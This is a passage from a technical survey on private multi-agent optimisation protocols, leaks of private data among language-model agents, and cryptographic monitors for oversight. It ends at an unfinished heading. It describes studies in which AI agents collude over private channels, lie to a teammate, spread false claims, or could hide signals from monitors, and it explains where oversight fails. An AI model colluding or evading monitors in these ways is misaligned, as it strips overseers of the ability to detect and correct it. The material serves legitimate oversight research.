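PC-SyncBB runs the synchronous branch-and-bound search with these tools. Each agent controls one variable, and the agents take turns in a public order. Each constraint involves two agents, who both know its table of costs. In Tassa and colleagues' example, four agents each choose 10, 20 or 30 and do arithmetic modulo 67.

1. The agents share an upper bound on the cost, which starts at 61, more than any solution could cost.
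2. The agent whose turn it is puts its possible values in a secret random order and tries the next one.
3. Together with each earlier agent with whom it has a constraint, it computes new shares of the cost of their two choices.
4. All the agents compare the cost so far with the upper bound and learn one bit.
5. If the cost is not lower, the agent tries its next value. If it is lower, the next agent takes over. When the last agent finds a lower cost, it announces a new optimum. Every agent then saves its current value, and its shares of the cost become its shares of the new bound.
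6. An agent that has run out of values hands the turn back, and the shares that depended on its choice return to zero. When the first agent runs out, the search is over and everyone adopts the value it last saved.

In the third step, two agents have to look up an entry in a table without telling each other the row or the column. Suppose agent 1 has chosen 20, the second of its values. It sends agent 2 the list (0, 1, 0), with each entry encrypted separately. The encryption uses the Paillier cipher, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers or multiply them by known numbers without decrypting them.

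Agent 2 chooses 30. In its copy of the table, the cost of that choice is 4, 1 or 0, depending on what agent 1 has chosen. Agent 2 picks a random number, 35, and subtracts it from each cost to get 36, 33 and 32 modulo 67. It multiplies each result by the matching encrypted entry, adds up the products and sends the sum to agent 1. Agent 1 decrypts the sum and gets 33, while agent 2 keeps 35. These two shares add up to 68, which equals the correct cost of 1 modulo 67. Agent 1 cannot tell which column agent 2 used, and the encryption keeps agent 2 from seeing which entry in the list was the 1.

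In this run the first complete solution costs 8. The search later finds one that costs 7 and then the optimum, at 3.

Tassa and colleagues prove that a coalition of fewer than half the agents cannot learn the choices of agents outside it or the constraints between them. They acknowledge a small leak, because every agent hears the announcement of each new optimum and can get some indication from the number of announcements of whether the other agents have constraints with each other. To remove the leak, the agents would have to try every combination of choices, which is practical only for tiny problems.

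The guarantee is also narrower than the scheduling example requires. PC-SyncBB hides a constraint from agents outside it, but A wants to hide its valuations from B, which shares a meeting with A. Tassa and colleagues leave to future work the problems in which each side of a constraint has its own private costs. For their scheduling tests, they gave each participant a separate copy of each meeting and treated every copy as a virtual agent. The condition about coalitions then applies to virtual agents, so in the running example B would control two of the four and could break the guarantee alone.

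### Earlier versions that assume no coalitions

Grinshpoun and Tassa's P-SyncBB, an earlier private version of the same search, lets agents see some of the costs and assignments but uses cryptography to stop them from inferring other agents' private data. This works against a single curious agent. If the first agent in the order colludes with a later one, the two can learn the cost of a partial solution and may learn about constraints among the agents between them.

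Léauté and Faltings started from DPOP, an algorithm in which agents pass tables up a tree. They avoided search because its running time depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, so in scheduling it can reveal how busy people are. They worked with yes-or-no constraints, such as whether a user is free, and built three main versions of the algorithm.

In P-DPOP, agents replace the names of variables and values with random codenames. They also add large random numbers to the tables. An agent higher up the tree issued these numbers, so it can subtract them. This masking only works if a table depends on the choices of more than one agent. In the running example, C's table depends only on B's choice, so B would still learn which slots C can accept.

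P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP also hides decisions. The agents rebuild the tree once for each variable, and each time only the agent at the top fixes a value, so no agent sends its decision down the tree. P²-DPOP encrypts the tables so that the agents can decrypt them only by working together. Its cipher cannot combine encrypted tables from two branches, so the agents have to form a line, which makes the tables larger.

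| Algorithm | Agents | Topology | Constraints | Decisions | Safe against coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | full | partial | partial | partial | no |
| P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP | full | partial | partial | full | no |
| P²-DPOP | full | partial | full | full | no |
| P-SyncBB | none | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PC-SyncBB | none | yes, with a slight leak | yes | yes | under half the agents |

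PC-SyncBB gives no agent privacy because all the agents must be able to contact each other. No algorithm in this table both hides who is negotiating and guards against coalitions.

### What the protection costs

A single secure comparison is quick. In Tassa and colleagues' tests on Amazon servers, it took 4.3 milliseconds with 5 agents and 26 milliseconds with 19. Using the garbled circuit instead took 7.2 milliseconds with 5 agents and 139 milliseconds with 19. If the agents prepared their circuits in advance, however, running the comparison took only 3.6 milliseconds, even with 19 agents.

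The protected search is slow because it makes so many comparisons. On random problems with seven agents and six values each, P-SyncBB took about a hundred times as long as the unprotected search, and PC-SyncBB took about a hundred times as long as P-SyncBB, making it roughly 10,000 times slower than the unprotected search. PC-SyncBB could still solve map-colouring problems with up to 19 agents in what Tassa and colleagues consider reasonable time, but each agent had only three values. They found it unsuitable for networks in which a few agents have many connections.

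Protection takes less time if one assumes less collusion. When Tassa and colleagues assumed that at most two agents would collude, a randomly chosen committee of five could do the comparisons, and the search ran up to five or six times faster. They recommend P-SyncBB when nobody suspects collusion.

Léauté and Faltings tested their algorithms on scheduling meetings between pairs of agents from a group of three, with eight time slots and a running-time limit of ten minutes. P²-DPOP could schedule up to four meetings. P-DPOP could schedule six and was only slightly slower than ordinary DPOP. On graph colouring problems, P-DPOP solved cases with 22 agents in a median time of under 30 seconds, but hiding the decisions as well made it between 10 and 1,000 times slower. A modern computer would do better than those used in these 2013 tests, but it would handle only a few more meetings because the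 algorithms' tables can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Agents can also save time by outsourcing the computation. In *Privacy preserving solution of DCOPs by mediation*, Kogan, Tassa and Grinshpoun (2023) have the agents send shares of their inputs to several outside servers. The servers run Max-Sum, an approximate method, on the shares and return messages from which each agent can extract its own decision. If most of the servers are honest, no coalition of agents of any size can break the protection. Kogan and colleagues report much shorter running times than for PC-SyncBB, though some of the gain presumably comes from giving up the guarantee of an optimal solution.

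*Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy* (2025) deals with agents who each have a private set of acceptable solutions and need to find the best solution they all accept. It aims for privacy that holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. It also warns that when agents exchange estimates over many rounds, all but one could collude to learn about the remaining agent's set.

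### What remains for the overseer

Suppose the three assistants use a protocol of this kind that hides all their valuations, and the overseer has no keys. If the agents hand over their final decisions, the overseer can check rules about the outcome, such as that the two copies of each meeting must match and that B must never be in two meetings at once. It cannot check rules about what the agents entered into the protocol.

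The overseer can see who sent a message and when, but if the schedule turns out badly, it cannot tell whose numbers led to it. It has only message counts and running times for detecting problems that the rules don't cover. A sudden jump in either might mean that something is wrong, or just that everyone has a busy week.

The overseer also can't be sure that the agents followed the protocol. Léauté and Faltings list checking this without decrypting the messages as an open problem. An honest wrapper around each agent would help, but it gets the valuations from the agent and can't check whether they are true.

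The overseer loses most when agents collude. Tassa and colleagues call their algorithm "collusion secure", meaning that a coalition cannot learn other agents' secrets, but a coalition can still steer the result. Suppose again that B and C have their own reason to meet in slot 3. B reports a valuation of 2 for slot 2 instead of the true value of 0, and C reports 2 instead of 1. Given these reports, the protocol correctly finds that the best schedule puts AB in slot 1 and BC in slot 3. This schedule has a total reward of 9, while the best schedule under honest reports has a total reward of 10.

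Even an overseer who learned the winning total would not notice the lies, because B and C lied only about the slot the group rejected, and 9 is the true value of the chosen schedule. To measure the damage, the overseer would need the true valuations, which the protocol hides. In ordinary DPOP, the overseer could at least have read C's table and asked C's user about slot 2.

### Committing to inputs and certifying them

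One obvious response is to make the agents commit to their valuations. Each agent publishes a scrambled version of its valuation, which reveals nothing about the number. The agent can later disclose the number but cannot substitute a different one. If something looks wrong, an auditor can demand that the agents disclose their valuations.

For this to work, each agent must also prove that the numbers it feeds into the protocol are the ones in its envelope. In PC-SyncBB, an agent uses its cost tables every time it tries a value, and it could use different numbers each time. Tassa and colleagues call this the input consistency problem. They say that general solutions are quite resource-intensive and that their algorithm would need one designed for it. They leave this and all other malicious behaviour to future work.

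Even then, a commitment proves only that an agent used the same value throughout. C could commit to a false value of 2, use it at every step and reveal it at the audit.

Certification goes further, because somebody who knows the true value signs it. A company's calendar server could sign a statement that C's user has an appointment in slot 2. C would then prove that its input matches the signed statement without revealing the statement. This needs a signer who already holds the private data and whom the overseer trusts, as well as a proof that works with the encrypted protocol. Certification could suit facts that some system already records, such as appointments, stock levels or meter readings. But no server records a valuation, which is how much a user would mind losing a free hour, and the assistant itself may be guessing at it.

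If nobody can verify a preference, designers can try to make lying about it unprofitable. Silaghi and colleagues assume that some outside mechanism keeps the agents truthful, and mention the Clarke tax, which charges each agent for the loss that its report causes the others. If only C lies, moving its meeting to slot 3 as in the earlier example, C's user gains 1 and B's user loses 2, so C pays a tax of 2 and would have done better by telling the truth. To calculate the tax, the agents have to leave out each agent's costs in turn and find the best schedule for the others, which takes one more encrypted search per agent.

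The tax does not stop B and C from lying together. Since B also claims to dislike slot 2, moving the meeting to slot 3 appears to leave A and B no worse off, so C pays no tax. B pays none either, because the schedule is the best one for A and C according to their reported valuations.

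## What outputs, messages and actions reveal in teams of language-model agents

The encrypted protocols can protect valuations because each message holds numbers in a known format. Language-model agents mostly coordinate in ordinary sentences, and nobody can list in advance what a sentence may give away, so researchers have to run the agents and read what they write. The results are awkward for an overseer because the channels that leak the most private data are also the ones that show what the agents are doing.

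### How AgentLeak counts leaks

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a store of sensitive fields. The typical store holds 29 fields, and the task needs three of them. Two experts rated every field, and a field went on the permitted list only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it.

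The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a team of two, in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. They tested five models (Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). After dropping 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, they had 4,979 traces, each covering both versions of a task. Half the scenarios were ordinary, and in the other half an attacker planted misleading content where the agents would find it, or controlled a tool or one of the agents.

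Leak detection has three stages. A program looks for unique marker strings planted among the sensitive fields, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers and diagnosis codes. A small language model then judges whether the text conveys a protected fact in other words. For example, a message that mentions a patient's diabetes treatment leaks the diagnosis even if it leaves out the code. On 1,000 labelled passages, the procedure missed about 7 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless passages. An expert who checked 100 detected leaks agreed with 94 of them.

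The first two stages alone found only 18 per cent of the leaks in the labelled passages. Even a rule as simple as "send no diagnosis" is therefore hard to check by searching for fixed patterns. The monitor has to understand the messages, so it has to read them in full.

### Where the private data turned up

The table gives the share of traces in which at least one field leaked.

| Channel | Traces with a leak |
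|---|---|
| Single agent, final output | 43.2% |
| Team, final output | 27.2% |
| Team, messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Team, shared memory | 46.7% |
| Team, any of these three channels | 68.9% |

Teams exposed less private data than single agents in their final outputs, but they exposed private data in more traces overall. The prompts may partly explain the difference in outputs, since the coordinator received a more structured version of the task. Counting leaks in shared memory did not increase the number of traces with leaks, because every trace that leaked there also leaked in a message or in the output.

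El Yagoubi and colleagues say that audits of outputs alone miss 41.7 per cent of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, the output was clean but a message or the memory was not. About 3,430 traces (68.9 per cent) leaked somewhere, while 27.2 per cent leaked in the output, so an auditor who read only the outputs would miss about 60 per cent of the traces that leaked. Traces with a clean output but a leak elsewhere were most common in healthcare, at 62 per cent of its traces, and least common in corporate work, at 25 per cent.

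All five models leaked private data more often in messages than in outputs. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which leaked data in messages in 77 per cent of traces and in outputs in 17 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least on both channels, but it still leaked data in messages in 28 per cent of traces, compared with 3 per cent for outputs. A later paper, *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), tries to explain why language models leak more personal data to agents than to humans.

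In El Yagoubi and colleagues' main experiment, agents leaked private data in their messages about as often without attacks as with them. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the ordinary scenarios, 70.6 per cent of those with weak attacks and 66.3 per cent of those with strong ones. The researchers partly blame attackers for the leaks, because a smaller test without attacks found leaks in the messages of only 28 to 35 per cent of runs, but the main experiment doesn't support this explanation.

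A leak here means that one agent shared more data than necessary with another agent in the same system, not necessarily that an outsider saw it. That offers an overseer little reassurance, because reading the messages would spread the data further. A trace counts the same whether one field leaked or twenty.

In a test of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, and their logs leaked even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74 per cent for tools and 85 per cent for logs. The logs included the agents' reasoning, and an agent may think about a diagnosis that it then decides not to send. That reasoning could help an overseer tell a careless agent from a dishonest one, but the overseer would also see the diagnosis.

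### Newer models and larger teams

All five models date from 2024, and AgentLeak's teams had only two members. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, October 2026) extended the work to newer models and larger teams. It used 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios, tracked one protected field in each, and varied which agents could talk to each other. The original pair was the baseline. The other arrangements were a coordinator with six workers; groups of four, seven and ten equals; and a hierarchy of seven agents with two middle managers.

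With Qwen3-32B, in 61 to 63 per cent of scenarios the protected field leaked somewhere, however the agents were arranged, but the arrangement affected who received it. Ogundoyin and Ikram counted how often the field reached an agent that was outside the original pair and had no permission to see it. This rate is zero for the pair by definition. It was 34 to 39 per cent with one coordinator and six workers, 43 to 48 per cent among equals, and 50 to 52 per cent in the hierarchy. Team size made little difference among equals, since ten agents spread the data about as widely as four did.

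They repeated the experiment with three other models. In the larger teams, the field reached an added agent in these shares of scenarios:

| Model | Lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57–66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35–50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–24% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 9–12% |

GPT-5-mini is newer than Llama 3.3 but leaked far more, so newer models do not reliably leak less. Neither of the two newest models in the table was among the most capable by late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how the most capable models would behave. Gemini-3.7-Flash had a low rate mostly because it passed on identifiers, such as account numbers and dates of birth, in under 4 per cent of cases. It passed on internal notes in 36 per cent of cases and criminal histories in 64 per cent, and a pattern filter would miss most of those leaks.

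The software that connects the agents affected leak rates more than the model did. Across eight popular frameworks running Qwen3-32B, leak rates ranged from 0.3 per cent in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43 per cent in AutoGen. Frameworks also differ in how far data travels. In AutoGen's version of the hierarchy, the field reached an added agent in 34 per cent of runs when one sat next to the agent that first held the data, but in only 3 per cent when every added agent was at least two steps away. The corresponding rates in LangGraph were 56 and 60 per cent. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that AutoGen's agents have to retell the information at each step and often drop it, while LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can consult. A shared state gives an overseer one place to look, but it also lets private data reach every agent.

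In the distributed constraint algorithms, an overseer could combine messages to work out valuations that no single message contained. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect by pooling the views of two agents that both lacked the protected value, and their result is more reassuring. A model flagged 503 apparent reconstructions in 172,949 pairs, but all were rejected in a manual check. A more persistent observer might do better, but most of the leakage in these experiments came from agents stating protected information directly.

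Agents often disclosed protected values because they were asked. In scripted conversations of up to twenty turns, they disclosed the protected value in 26 per cent of the turns that asked them to confirm something, and in under 3 per cent of any other kind of turn. Instructing an agent to keep data private may not prevent disclosure. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura and colleagues told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini not to reveal private information about any other agent. When a second agent asked for personal details that the first had learned in an earlier conversation, the first agent gave them, and a judge model rated them fully accurate. This test covered only one small model and one attack.

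### Removing private data before anyone reads it

Most existing defences filter only the final output. In AgentLeak scenarios chosen to test defences, an output filter cut the leak rate in the final output from 48 per cent to 1 per cent but left the rate in internal channels at 31 per cent. Asking the agents to respect privacy cut the rate in the final output to 19 per cent, but the rate in internal channels only to 29 per cent.

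El Yagoubi and colleagues also built an interceptor to mask unneeded fields in messages and memory. Across 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. Task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because the interceptor masked data that some agents needed.

A filter can avoid some of that damage by checking who is about to receive a value. Ogundoyin and Ikram's recipient-aware filter let through 94 per cent of permitted disclosures, whereas masking every detected value let through only 21 per cent. Forbidden disclosures got through at about the same rate, 29 per cent with the filter and 28 per cent with masking. Nearly all the filter's failures were values that the detector hadn't recognised.

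Masked messages are safer for an overseer to read, so a filter like this could serve oversight as well as privacy. It can also destroy evidence. If the interceptor removes the medical record from the scheduling agent's message before anything reaches the log, the record stays private, but the overseer can't see that the agent tried to send it. The interceptor would have to report each attempt, with the agent's name and the type of field but not its contents. Those reports would be enough to enforce the rule about diagnoses, though they wouldn't help with a problem that nobody thought to write a rule about.

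### When every agent in a chain keeps to its limit

A tempting shortcut is to set a privacy limit for each agent and check the agents one at a time. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what such limits guarantee when agents work in a chain and each passes its output to the next. They measured leakage by mutual information, the average amount that an output tells an observer about a secret. Suppose there are $N$ agents, and the output of agent $i$ reveals at most $\epsilon_i$ about that agent's own secret. They prove that the final output then reveals at most

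$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\epsilon_i$$

about all the secrets together. If five agents have the same limit $\epsilon$, the bound is $31\epsilon$.

This is an upper bound, so leakage may grow more slowly. The bound is also loose. If the agents' public inputs are unrelated to the secrets and to each other, a later agent can only pass on what it received, and the total leakage cannot exceed the sum of the agents' limits, $5\epsilon$, which is still five times what each agent was allowed.

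A worse leak is possible when agents share information outside the chain. Suppose A adds a random two-digit case number to its private valuation and passes on the last two digits of the result, which reveal nothing about the valuation without the case number. B knows the case number, subtracts it, and writes A's valuation in the final output. Both agents pass their individual checks because neither agent's output reveals its own secret, but anyone who reads the final output learns A's valuation.

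In experiments where small open models answered medical exam questions, average leakage for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Training that penalised leakage reduced these averages to 0.06 and 0.14, but success on harmless requests fell by six percentage points. The models are old and far smaller than those in commercial use, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

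In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in language-model agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) likewise treat privacy as a property of a whole run. They found no benchmark that tests an agent under one privacy policy across all the data it touches. An overseer checking such a policy also has to follow data from one agent to the next, so it needs to see the messages between them.

### Measuring collusion by what agents do

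A second reason messages matter to an overseer is that colluding agents have to coordinate somehow. But agents may discuss a plan and never carry it out, or favour each other without saying much. *Colosseum*, by Nakamura and colleagues, therefore checks messages and actions separately. Its agents work on distributed constraint optimisation problems, where every choice has a known reward, such as sharing out software tickets, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies around hospitals.

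The measure of actions rests on regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If $r_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s reward when the team chooses $x$, its regret is

$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' choices. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. It is positive when the coalition's members came closer than their teammates to the best they could do.

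The scheduling example does not suit this measure, because an assistant that alone changed its copy of a meeting would miss the meeting. Suppose instead that A, B and C each pick one of four preparation jobs. Each assistant earns the reward in the table for its job, or nothing if another assistant picked the same one.

| Assistant | Agenda | Room | Minutes | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
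| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The best allocation gives A the agenda, B the room and C the minutes, for a total of 12. Suppose B and C agree in private that B will take the agenda and C the minutes. B also falsely tells A that somebody has already booked the room. A takes the slides, and the total drops to $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$. A could have earned 3 by booking the room, so its regret is 2. B and C could not have done better, so theirs is 0. The coalition advantage is $2 - 0 = 2$.

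If B had not lied, A would have booked the room and earned 3. Nobody could then have gained by switching alone, so the coalition advantage would have been 0. But B would still have earned 1 more than in the best allocation, and A 2 less. A coalition that simply takes the good jobs first therefore shows up in the total, which drops from 12 to 11, but not in the coalition advantage.

An overseer who watches only the team's total reward can also miss collusion. In the hospital environment, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to increase their members' rewards without lowering the team's. When a coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, the coalition usually gained and the team did about as well as it did without collusion, so the hospital's overall performance would not have revealed the collusion. Coalitions of departments only had fewer options and were less successful,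 which is a reason to watch the agents that control shared resources most closely.

### A private channel and no instruction to collude

*Colosseum* reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues chose the pair at random and described the channel neutrally. They compared each run with one in which all the agents shared a public channel. In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They tested 19 models, each on ten versions of the task.

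A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single human rater's did.

| Condition | Coalition advantage rose | Judge's score rose by a point or more |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Private channel, told to favour the pair | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

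The two columns use different thresholds. Any gain in advantage counts, however small, so 11 of 19 is close to chance, while the judge's score has to rise by a full point on a five-point scale. This difference may be why the first row seems to show agents colluding in their actions while their messages look innocent, which Nakamura and colleagues describe as hidden collusion.

However, the paper's own significance tests show that the private channel reliably changed how the agents talked, but they give no good evidence that it changed who benefited. Across all the models, the judge's score rose by 0.51 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, and the p-value was 0.25.

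GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task because it had earlier shown a large gain in advantage. They again found a gain, of 2.18 with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. Choosing the model for its earlier result makes the finding exploratory, as they acknowledge.

It is also unclear whether secrecy or the extra room to talk caused the change. A second channel that everybody could read would have helped separate the two. The privacy itself may also have affected the judge's scores, since one of its scoring guides lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion.

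Some messages are hard for the judge to interpret. In one ordinary run, an agent told its partner which task it wanted, suggested others that would suit the partner, and proposed that they avoid duplicating work. That could be the start of a coalition, or just good teamwork. An agent instructed to favour the pair was easier to read. It wrote, "let's keep nudging the others about posters if needed". Pairs running on Kimi K2 also plotted, but then chose badly, even when they got to choose before everyone else.

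### What it takes to catch a coalition

Reading the messages works well when the agents say what they are doing. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told a pair of agents to collude and had a monitor read their private channel. Whenever the monitor found the agents dividing up tasks between themselves, it reported this on the public board. Across 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

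The monitor's report gave the agents' names, a short summary without quotations, and the relevant message numbers. An overseer could act on such a report without reading the conversation. The monitor still had to read the whole conversation, which required knowing that the channel existed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board that nobody had approved. Agents may also hide signals in innocent-looking text, and a monitor that reads every word can still miss them.

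Actions are harder to hide, but judging them requires a different kind of private data. To calculate A's regret in the example above, an overseer must know what every free job was worth to A, including the ones A never mentioned. In *Colosseum*'s ticket environment, the cost of a task depends on an engineer's skills and free hours, and each agent keeps its costs private. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate regret because they had written the reward functions. An overseer who stops reading messages to protect people's privacy, and asks for their rewards instead, may learn more about them than before.

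The agents could compute the coalition advantage under encryption and reveal only the result. That would keep the rewards secret, but B and C could lie about the option nobody chose, as in the encrypted scheduling protocols. If both claim that booking the room was worth 6 to them, each appears to have a regret of 2, the same as A, and the coalition advantage disappears.

The overseer would also have to know which agents to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents were in the coalition because they had put them there. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and some will come out ahead by luck. From one run of one task, an overseer could not tell a lucky pair from a colluding one. Repeated runs would help, but the overseer would then need every agent's rewards for every run. The experiments also covered only single decisions, mostly by teams of identical models with an explicit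 goal, and few real teams have a goal written down as a sum.

Sometimes a much smaller disclosure is enough. In one test, colluding agents spread a false claim that another agent's user was away all week. In 8 of 40 cases, the agents who heard the claim believed it. When Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a reliable record of that user's availability, no agent believed the claim, but every agent could also see when the user was free. Confirming or denying the specific claim would have revealed less.

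A developer can also train a small classifier to look for signs of deception or secret coordination in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier might catch a coalition whose messages look harmless. But it would need training examples of collusion, and a way to combine readings from several agents if each looked normal on its own. It would also need access to the models' internals, which a company that rents its models from a provider usually lacks.

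Sharing activations instead of text can also expose private data. As Lahjouji and Colaco note, attackers can recover text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents, and activations are similar data. Using activations would improve privacy only if the detector ran next to the model and passed on only its score. The overseer would then have to rely on a score that it could not check against the messages.

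## Checking a rule on data the monitor cannot read

An overseer can also have the agents' behaviour checked without anybody reading their messages. Secure computation let the assistants find a schedule without showing each other their valuations, and the same techniques can test a trace of the agents' behaviour against a rule. The agents' side supplies the trace, the monitor supplies the rule, and the monitor learns only whether the agents have broken it. Several research groups have built such monitors since 2022, all of which need a rule exact enough for a small machine to apply.

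### A rule as a state machine

Henzinger and colleagues call the monitored party the system. In a team of agents, this would be the wrapper software. In each round $r$ the system produces an observation $\sigma_r$. The specification has a state $\mu_r$, which holds whatever the rule has to remember from earlier rounds, and two functions:

$$\mu_{r+1} = \text{nextstate}(\sigma_r, \mu_r), \qquad \text{flag}_r = \text{flag}(\sigma_r, \mu_r).$$

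The flag is 1 if the system has broken the rule and 0 otherwise. A round can last as long as the application requires. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a day for a bank, a month for a hospital and a second for an autopilot.

Suppose the overseer of the three scheduling assistants forbids each assistant from moving other assistants' meetings more than twice a day. The state is one counter per assistant. An observation records who moved a meeting, who had booked it and whether a new day has begun. The next-state function resets the counters to zero on a new day and adds 1 to an assistant's counter when it moves another assistant's meeting. The flag function outputs 1 if an assistant whose counter is already at 2 moves another assistant's meeting.

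Say that A booked meeting AB in slot 1 and C booked meeting BC in slot 2. One day might go like this:

| Round | Event | Counters before (A, B, C) | Flag | Counters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B moves AB to slot 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | A moves AB back to slot 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | B moves BC to slot 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 4 | C moves BC back to slot 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
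| 5 | B moves BC to slot 3 | 0, 2, 0 | 1 | – |

A and C moved only meetings they had booked themselves, so their counters stayed at zero. The rule's memory fits into six bits, two for each counter. The monitor should learn only the flags in the table, so it has to compute both functions without seeing the events or the counters. The parties make this possible with a garbled circuit, the technique used earlier to compare two hidden costs. The circuit for this rule would probably need about a hundred gates.

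### One garbled gate

Part of the flag function is an AND gate. Its left input is 1 if B's counter is 2, and its right input is 1 if B is moving someone else's meeting. Suppose for now that the system has both bits and the monitor should learn only the output.

The system picks two random strings, called labels, for each wire: $L^0$ and $L^1$ for the left input, $R^0$ and $R^1$ for the right input, and $S^0$ and $S^1$ for the output. It then encrypts the correct output label under each pair of one left and one right label.

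| Left | Right | Output | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $S^0$, locked with $L^0$ and $R^0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $S^0$, locked with $L^0$ and $R^1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $S^0$, locked with $L^1$ and $R^0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $S^1$, locked with $L^1$ and $R^1$ |

The system shuffles the four entries and sends them to the monitor with the labels for the actual inputs. In round 5 these labels are $L^1$ and $R^1$, which look random to the monitor. The monitor tries to decrypt all four entries with them. Henzinger and colleagues attach a string of one hundred 1s to every output label before encrypting it, so the monitor can recognise the one entry it has decrypted correctly, which in this round contains $S^1$.

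If this is the last gate, the system also reveals to the monitor that $S^1$ stands for 1, and this value is the flag. Otherwise, the monitor uses $S^1$ as a key to the next gate without learning what it stands for. The monitor can therefore evaluate a circuit of any size while being able to read only the final bit.

If the monitor has to supply an input of its own, the two parties use oblivious transfer. In this protocol, the monitor receives the label for its bit but learns nothing about the other label, and the system does not find out which label the monitor received.

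### One message per round

An ordinary garbled circuit can be used for only one answer, but a monitor needs an answer every round, along with the counters from the previous round. Standard techniques for passing on those counters take at least three messages per round, because each round involves an oblivious transfer. Henzinger and colleagues found a way to do it with one message per round.

In their protocol for an open specification, which both parties know, the monitor uses oblivious transfer once, at the start, to get labels for the initial state. After that, every round goes as follows:

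1. The system garbles the whole circuit again with fresh labels. The exceptions are the wires that bring in the state, which keep the labels they had as outputs of the previous round.
2. It sends the garbled gates, the labels for its new observation and the meaning of the two flag labels, all in one message.
3. The monitor works through the gates, reads the flag and keeps the labels for the new state.

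After round 3 in the example, the monitor holds labels that encode a 2 for B's counter. It cannot tell them from labels for 0 or 1, but they open the right entries in round 4. The protocol can also hide the state from the system if the monitor starts from a secret state. In this example, the counters start at zero and the system knows the rule, so it can compute the counts itself.

### Hiding the rule from the agents

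The method above fails if the monitor wants to keep its rule secret, because the system can garble a circuit only if it knows how the gates are connected. Cryptographers call this problem private function evaluation. One party holds the function, the other holds the data, and neither should learn what the other has.

Henzinger and colleagues build the hidden circuit entirely from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the system learns nothing from the type of gate. They hide the wiring with exponents. During setup, the monitor picks a random number $g$ for each gate's output wire. For each gate's input wire, it takes the $g$ of the wire that feeds it and raises that to a secret exponent $t$. It sends the system all these numbers but none of the exponents. In a suitable large group, nobody knows an efficient way to tell which $g^t$ came from which $g$. This is the decisional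 Diffie–Hellman assumption, on which much everyday encryption also depends. Each round, the system raises every number to two secret exponents of its own, one to make the labels for 0 and one to make the labels for 1.

A small example shows why the monitor can still follow the wiring. Suppose the monitor picks $g = 2$ and $t = 3$, and sends the system $g = 2$ and $g^t = 8$. The system's exponent for a 1 is 5. Its label for a 1 leaving the first gate is $2^5 \equiv 9 \pmod{23}$, and its label for a 1 entering the second gate is $8^5 \equiv 16 \pmod{23}$. When the monitor opens the first gate, it gets 9 and computes $9^3 \equiv 16 \pmod{23}$, which is the label it needs for the second gate. The system prepares both labels without learning that the gates are connected, though it does learn how many gates there are.

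With both parties running on one personal computer, the hidden protocol took 0.24 seconds per round for a 118-gate rule about blood sugar and 18.9 seconds for a 7,127-gate rule about who enters and leaves an office building. The open protocol is faster because it uses random strings instead of exponents. Henzinger and colleagues consider circuits of around 100,000 gates feasible. At the rate of the office example, a hidden rule of that size would take about four and a half minutes per round. That is fast enough for a hospital that reports once a month but too slow for three assistants that exchange messages every few seconds.

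The time per round depends much more on the rule than on the amount of data. When the researchers added records from internal doors that the rule ignored, the messages grew because the system sends a label for every bit of data, but the time per round hardly changed. This suits agent teams, which produce long traces but may have short rules.

### Who learns the verdict

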